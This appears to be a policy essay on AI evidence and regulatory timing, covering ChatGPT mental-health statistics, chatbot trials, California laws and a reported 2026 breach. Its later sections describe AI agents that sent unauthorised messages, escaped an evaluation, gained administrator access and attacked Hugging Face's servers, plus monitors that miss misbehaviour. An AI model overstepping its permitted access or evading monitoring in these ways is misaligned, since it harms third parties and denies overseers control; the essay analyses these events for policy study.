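About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap.

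OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Because such cases are rare, even a small false alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 1 million of the 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning and that the software detects 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users, it adds about 400,000 people, so a third of the 1.2 million it flags are false alarms. If an update raised the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the estimate would rise to about 1.6 million even though users' behavior had not changed.

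Even a perfect estimate would not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these people would have had suicidal thoughts without it, and some may turn to it because they have nobody else to tell. Suppose that 1,200 of the 1.2 million attempt suicide in the following month. If 1,200 would have done so without ChatGPT, its net effect is zero. If 1,500 would have, it prevented a net 300 attempts, and if 900 would have, it caused a net 300. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is compatible with all three cases. Even if the net effect were zero, ChatGPT could have harmed 300 people and helped 300 others.

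To measure how its models respond, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to define good and bad replies. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. On a set of difficult conversations, experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings across the mental health topics, so clinicians often disagree about what a good answer is.

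Better replies probably help, but these figures describe the model, not its users. The conversation is also a poor guide to what happened next, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, found a doctor, switched to another chatbot or come to harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow users outside the chat, with their consent, through surveys or medical records. They would also need a similar group of people who had no chatbot or a different version of it.

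### Trials of chatbots and mental health

The cleanest way to make two groups similar is to assign people at random. In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations (Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). At first the voice chatbots seemed better than text at reducing loneliness, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

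People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare one kind of chatbot with another but cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) did include people without access to the chatbot. The trial enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot, the researchers' own chatbot, while others stayed on a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms among the Therabot users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, a larger improvement than on the waiting list. But Therabot was built for therapy and staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence of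 how a general-purpose chatbot affects someone who uses it alone.

Neither trial was large enough to measure an effect on suicide. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a group of 981 users would include one or two with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. For an outcome that affects 0.15% of people, a trial would need about 31,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 2.2 million participants.

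Only a company with very many users could easily run a trial of that size, for example by giving a random half of them an update a month before the rest. If early evidence showed that the update protected people in crisis, delaying it would be hard to justify. A trial is easier to justify when the company does not know whether a new feature, such as a longer memory, helps or harms users.

Causal evidence is scarce even in education, where it is much easier to produce because exams already measure outcomes and a school can give AI to one class and not another. Education Week reported in November 2026 that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This suggests that how people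 use AI may matter as much as whether they use it, and a count of users would not show the difference.

### Rules that require measurement

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that people use for companionship, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which includes a measure known as Adam's Law. The state's earlier law on companion chatbots required operators to take certain steps when they knew a user was a minor. The new law requires them to determine users' ages or protect everyone as if they were children, according to the National Law Review. It takes effect in January 2027, and most of the duties start that July. By default, children will be limited to one hour of continuous use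 and two hours a day. Operators that admit children must also produce several kinds of evidence.

| Requirement | When | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment by the operator | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | Harms the operator expects |
| Tests of the design with children and parents | By January 2028, then every two years | Whether families can find and use the safety features |
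| Public complaint system run by the attorney general | By January 2028 | Harms that people notice and connect with a chatbot |
| Preserved conversations | For at least three years after a known death or serious self-harm based on chatbot conversations | What the chatbot told one child |
| Independent audit | By January 2029 or before first release, then every two years and before riskier changes | An outsider's view of the operator's child safety measures |

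Operators must send the attorney general a summary of each audit and publish a shorter version. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many small companies whose main product is a companion chatbot.

These measures should uncover faults that an operator has missed or ignored, and preserved conversations could settle disputes about individual cases. An audit can check whether a crisis protocol exists and works as the company describes, but not whether it reduces the number of children who harm themselves. None of the measures requires a comparison with children who do not use the chatbot. Complaints have the usual weaknesses of incident counts.

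The law's privacy rules could make better research harder. Operators may use or share a child's personal information only for limited purposes, such as running the service, protecting safety or complying with the law. A study of whether a chatbot harms children might count as protecting safety, but a cautious company could decide it does not. Parents would have good reason to object if companies shared their children's conversations freely, so any study would need secure access and consent.

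The time limits could still produce useful evidence. They will apply by default to users aged 17 but not to those who have just turned 18. If researchers could survey both groups, a sudden difference in sleep or distress at the eighteenth birthday would suggest that the limits have an effect. Researchers would have to allow for other changes at that age, such as leaving school, and for teenagers who lie about their birthdays. They could avoid relying on the age cutoff by comparing California's teenagers with those in other states, but only if companies did not introduce the same limits everywhere.

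## Whether the evidence arrives in time to change decisions

Even accurate evidence is of little use if it reaches officials too late to prevent the harm. Someone has to detect and report an event, investigators have to find out what went wrong, officials or executives have to decide what to do, and their decision has to take effect. If one of these steps takes months, speeding up the others helps little.

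### Where the time goes

Outsiders can date these steps better for the Hugging Face breach than for any other AI incident of 2026. The count below runs from May 12, when OpenAI's agents first sent one another unauthorised messages, to November 16, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI.

| Step | Hugging Face breach | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 69 days, until OpenAI linked its agents to the breach | 72 days for the false police tip; about 13 months for the first visa forms |
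| Detection to report | 1 day | 9 days for the police tip; some weeks for the German wiki |
| Report to finding | 36 days, until OpenAI's technical report | 78 days for METR's assessment at Anthropic |
| Finding to decision | 82 days, until the lawsuit | None for the White House's demand for disclosure, which came the day Anthropic announced the visa case |
| Decision to effect | Unknown, because no court has ruled | About 3 months for SB 53 to come into force; almost 28 months for California's register of AI auditors |

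The steps add up to 188 days, or 128 if the count starts with the break-in on July 11. Reporting took one day. In November the governor's expert panel recommended that California cut its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. A shorter deadline would put pressure on a company that stays silent, as OpenAI did about the wiki, but it would have saved no time here. More than a third of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, and most of the rest came after it had published its explanation.

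The White House acted quickly because it did not wait for an investigation, or even define an incident.

A lawsuit directly binds only one company, and a rule for the whole industry takes longer. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that in late November Governor Newsom wanted the legislature to pass new AI rules within 30 days. He predicted that they would otherwise come "five, six months later" under the next governor. Passage would then fall in May or June 2027, about a year after the agents' first messages. An ordinary California law takes effect the following January. A two-thirds vote can make it take effect immediately, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses.

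Existing laws also involve delays. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due in 2027, and New York's first summary and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. If incidents occur evenly through the year, the public learns of them from a yearly summary six months later on average. Lawmakers may see individual reports sooner, but companies can have material removed as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

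### What happens to AI in 188 days

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. At that pace, 188 days would bring as much progress as about 376 days did before. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, while California was still deciding how to respond to a July breach.

Evidence about an old model may not apply to a new one, and reassuring evidence goes out of date sooner than alarming evidence. If a test shows that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, that is weak evidence about what a stronger successor can do. If the test shows that the model can help, later models probably can too, unless the developer adds safeguards. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but by the time it published that judgment in November, Anthropic had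 newer models.

Tests of safeguards can also become outdated. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI research, published in early November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A monitor that catches all misbehavior by this year's model may therefore miss some by next year's.

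Findings about a company's procedures stay useful longer than findings about a model. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced an alert to the agents and let the evaluation continue. If the company's procedures allowed that mistake, they will allow it with any later model until the company changes them. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so their investigation left out some of the evidence that would have stayed useful longest. A yearly audit therefore suits procedures better than models, because at the rate of three models in four months, a company would train about nine between audits.

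Some forecasts leave almost no time for this. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors as soon as summer 2027, after which progress could run 2 to 20 times as fast as now. At ten times the present pace, 188 days would bring more than five years of progress. Wiblin wants new rules in place within three to six months, or nine at most. Newsom's estimate of May or June falls inside that window, but a law taking effect the following January would miss it. The forecast may be wrong, and METR's evidence does not establish it, but waiting to find out would use up the months in which Wiblin wants the rules made.

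### Fast harms and slow ones

The same delay matters much less for a harm that takes ten years to build up than for one that takes a week. The table assumes that a harm grows evenly from the first event, and compares the 188 days before the lawsuit with the roughly 13 months before a new law, if California passes one in June 2027.

| Time the harm takes to build up | Share complete after 188 days | Share complete after 13 months |
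|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 2 years | 26% | 54% |
| 1 year | 52% | 100% |
| 1 week | 100% | 100% |

In the earlier worked example, the imperfect monitor became worthless once 62% of the loss occurred before its alarm. By that standard, the response to Hugging Face was fast enough for harms that build up over several years. For a harm that takes one year, the lawsuit would come just in time to be of some use, but the new law would come too late.

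Slow harms are often harder to notice, though, so detecting them may take much longer than 69 days. For example, nobody could name the day a chatbot began to make its users lonelier. A rise in cybercrime could also go unnoticed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added $5 billion a year, the total would rise by only 1%, too little to detect when the estimate is so uncertain. Yet $5 billion is five times the damage threshold for a single catastrophic incident under SB 53.

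Researchers can make slow harms easier to detect by measuring people's health, income or losses to fraud before a product spreads. Once nearly everyone uses the product, researchers can no longer take that baseline.

Officials have time to respond to a fast harm only if something smaller happens first. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No regulator could have investigated and intervened before it ended. But the agents sent their first unauthorised messages 60 days before they were inside the servers, which was long enough for OpenAI to stop them. If a disaster came without such warnings, only protections already in place could help, such as limits on who has the technology or hospitals that can run without their networks.

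### What followed the breach

OpenAI was one of the first to ask for a change in the law, calling for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security.

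That request would cover the Hugging Face breach but perhaps not much else. It doesn't clearly cover the agents on the German wiki, which wrote messages on public pages, or the visa applications, which exposed nobody's secrets. In the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks for a duty to monitor, which would not necessarily require a company to report what it finds.

In early September the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws urged AI companies to negotiate their own safety pact, with outside verification. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did not want the pact to replace legislation.

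Newsom signed California's two laws on AI auditors on September 9, but both bills predate the summer's incidents. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that the bill creating a register of auditors had a hearing in July 2025. The California Assembly had an analysis of SB 813, which creates the higher tier of auditors, by early July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The incidents may have made the bills easier to pass and sign. Their effect on the timetable is clearer, because Newsom issued an executive order telling agencies to fast-track both laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

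The same order convened the expert panel whose report Newsom released on November 18. The report's proposals go much further than anything the state had done before. The panel wants state officials to be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the panel would also extend reporting to cases where a company loses control of a model. A breach like the one in July would then count.

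The federal government chose voluntary measures, such as October's guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. In late September, leading AI executives had met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

Companies could act faster than either government. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. These changes may be the most useful result of the summer so far. But outsiders have little evidence of how well they work, and an exercise that METR published in October found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

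### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the breach in September and sued on November 16, according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law. Both are much broader than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

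Beyond Hugging Face, the complaint says that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The count comes from the company, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. International Business Times UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

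The figure also lacks a denominator. Anthropic's first review found problems in about one test run in 23,500. At that rate, 80 cases would imply nearly 1.9 million runs at OpenAI. But OpenAI may count cases differently, and one case can involve hundreds of agents. Without the number of runs and a shared definition of a case, nobody can tell whether OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than Anthropic does.

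The number still shows how little the public knew, because only a handful of OpenAI's cases had come to light in any detail. The state's lawyers struggled to learn more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

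Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made through any misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than a penalty of that size.

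The suit could also produce evidence, since the state can demand internal documents that might show what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June. But the company could contest each demand, and the documents might arrive too late to affect the new legislation. Meanwhile, other companies can see that a figure OpenAI gave the state appeared in the attorney general's statement against it. That strengthens the case for the safe harbor that GovAI wants to pilot for candid reports.

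### What has not changed

SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident and its 15-day deadline, has not changed since the breach. If the same breach happened tomorrow, state officials would presumably again find that it did not meet the threshold.

All bills still pending in the California legislature failed when its session ended on November 30, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026). The new legislature meets for about two hours on December 7, then breaks until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. In the meantime, Newsom plans an executive order so that agencies can prepare for laws that have not yet passed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the panel's report.

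The proposals concern sudden disasters. CalMatters notes that the report leaves out discrimination, job loss and children's mental health, although its advisers expect that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risk will find it easier to assess other harms. This round of reforms therefore gives less attention to slower harms, for which there is more time to learn.

Some of the people who had asked for more evidence have not changed their position either. In 2024 several members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom urging him to veto SB 1047, the earlier safety bill. They called the risks hypothetical and said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. After the breach, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna prefers a federal regulator. The breach killed no one,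 so it does not contradict the letter's claim about mass casualties.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but two years later he released proposals that include independent testing and shutdown powers. The Los Angeles Times describes him as a likely presidential contender in 2028, so he may have had political reasons for the change as well. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years.

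### The charge that asking for evidence delays action

Casper and colleagues quote both the 2024 letter and Newsom's veto message as examples of demands for evidence that postponed regulation. They see these demands as part of a longer history, which they call the "Deny and Delay Playbook". In the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted research that cast doubt on a risk and then argued that nobody knew enough to act. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess their subjects. The quotations come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and the 2024 letter.

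Similar wording does not show similar motives, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of people call for evidence-based policy. Their stronger argument is that the evidence itself is biased. AI companies publish what suits them, and researchers study what they can easily measure. Many academic computer scientists have taken money from the largest technology firms. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff might later find the record. An official who waits for more evidence will therefore see evidence that understates the risk, and waiting longer will not correct it.

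Casper and colleagues criticize, among other work, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They call its proposed milestones unworkably vague and object that five of its authors had undisclosed industry ties. A note was later added to the article stating that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

Bommasani and a different group of colleagues in effect replied in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends policies that generate evidence. On this view, a government can act and learn at the same time, because passing a disclosure law is an action that also lets it make later decisions sooner. Casper and colleagues want much the same thing. In February 2025 they listed 15 measures that would produce evidence and found that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government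 AI institute. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts AI.

The record of 2026 only modestly supports the claim that policy can make evidence arrive sooner. SB 53 was in force all year, yet the public learned about the main incidents from the companies, their victims and independent researchers. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's supporters can answer that it had been in force for only seven months when the first cases became public, and that legislators are now drafting improvements to a law already in operation.

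The same record also suggests that not every call for evidence is a delaying tactic. Alondra Nelson co-wrote the 2024 article asking for strong evidence, and once some had arrived, she helped develop strong measures as one of the four experts who advised on California's November report. The wait seems to have caused limited harm so far, as none of the known loss-of-control incidents killed anyone. The sceptics may have been right about the severity of the risk, or the agents' mistakes may only have happened to be harmless.

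### Deciding in advance

People who ask for more evidence can show they mean it by saying what evidence would be enough. Several AI companies have done something similar in their safety frameworks, through what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments". For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Because the company has already decided what to do, the finding should lead straight to action.

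A simple rule of this kind could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. Suppose OpenAI had committed to suspend any evaluation in which an agent reached a computer it had no permission to use, until someone outside the team had reviewed the case. If OpenAI had applied this rule after the June 27 alert, the evaluation would have stopped two weeks before the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

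A company that writes its own triggers can also choose weak ones. Anterola and colleagues found that companies set thresholds ad hoc and often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once wrote in its policy that the right cyber threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version. When one company adopts a weak trigger, its rivals face pressure to match it.

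Vague wording causes similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that a company did not adequately define "determined actor" or "reliably elicit" in its promise that a determined actor should not be able to reliably elicit weapons advice from its model. The company also committed to develop a stricter level of protection after a model crosses the threshold, so that protection would not yet exist at the time of the crossing.

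Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm each success causes. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $50 million. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss is $120 million, so the model adds $70 million. The added loss also depends on how the developer releases the model, so the same ability could cross a threshold if anyone can download the weights but stay below it if only vetted customers have access.

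The method makes disagreements easier to locate, but it needs numbers that nobody has measured well. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to set any threshold. The method also has the same problem with probability estimates that led Narayanan and Kapoor to reject cost-benefit analysis.

One proposed trigger for AI that speeds up AI research is based on the rate of progress. An auditor would measure progress, establish the earlier trend and check whether a new model breaks it. That check can be hard. In METR's work at Anthropic, reasonable analyses of the public benchmark index gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a trigger set at double the old pace would go off under some analyses and not others. A company would have good reason to argue for an analysis that kept it below the threshold. Officials could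 avoid that argument by specifying the index, the baseline period and the statistical method along with the threshold.

Triggers also need a margin for the time between tests. If a company tests a model every three months, the model can cross the dangerous level just after a test and go unnoticed for almost three months. The company therefore has to set the threshold below the dangerous level by at least as much as the model might improve in three months. If AI progress speeds up, the company needs a larger margin or more frequent tests.

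California's panel proposes giving state officials standby authority to cap automated AI research once it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but does not recommend a cap now. AI Special Session's *Newsom: Call a Special Session on AI Safety* calls for an immediate cap because it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. The panel's approach would keep the benefits of automated research until there is evidence against it, but someone would still have to decide when the risk had become material, probably while a company disputed it.

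The legislature could speed up that decision by writing a measurable limit into the law. According to Wiblin, the cap would apply to the computing power a company devotes to AI systems that do AI research, and the panel already wants companies to disclose that amount. The law could also give a missed or late test the same consequence as a failed one, so that companies would gain nothing by delaying it.
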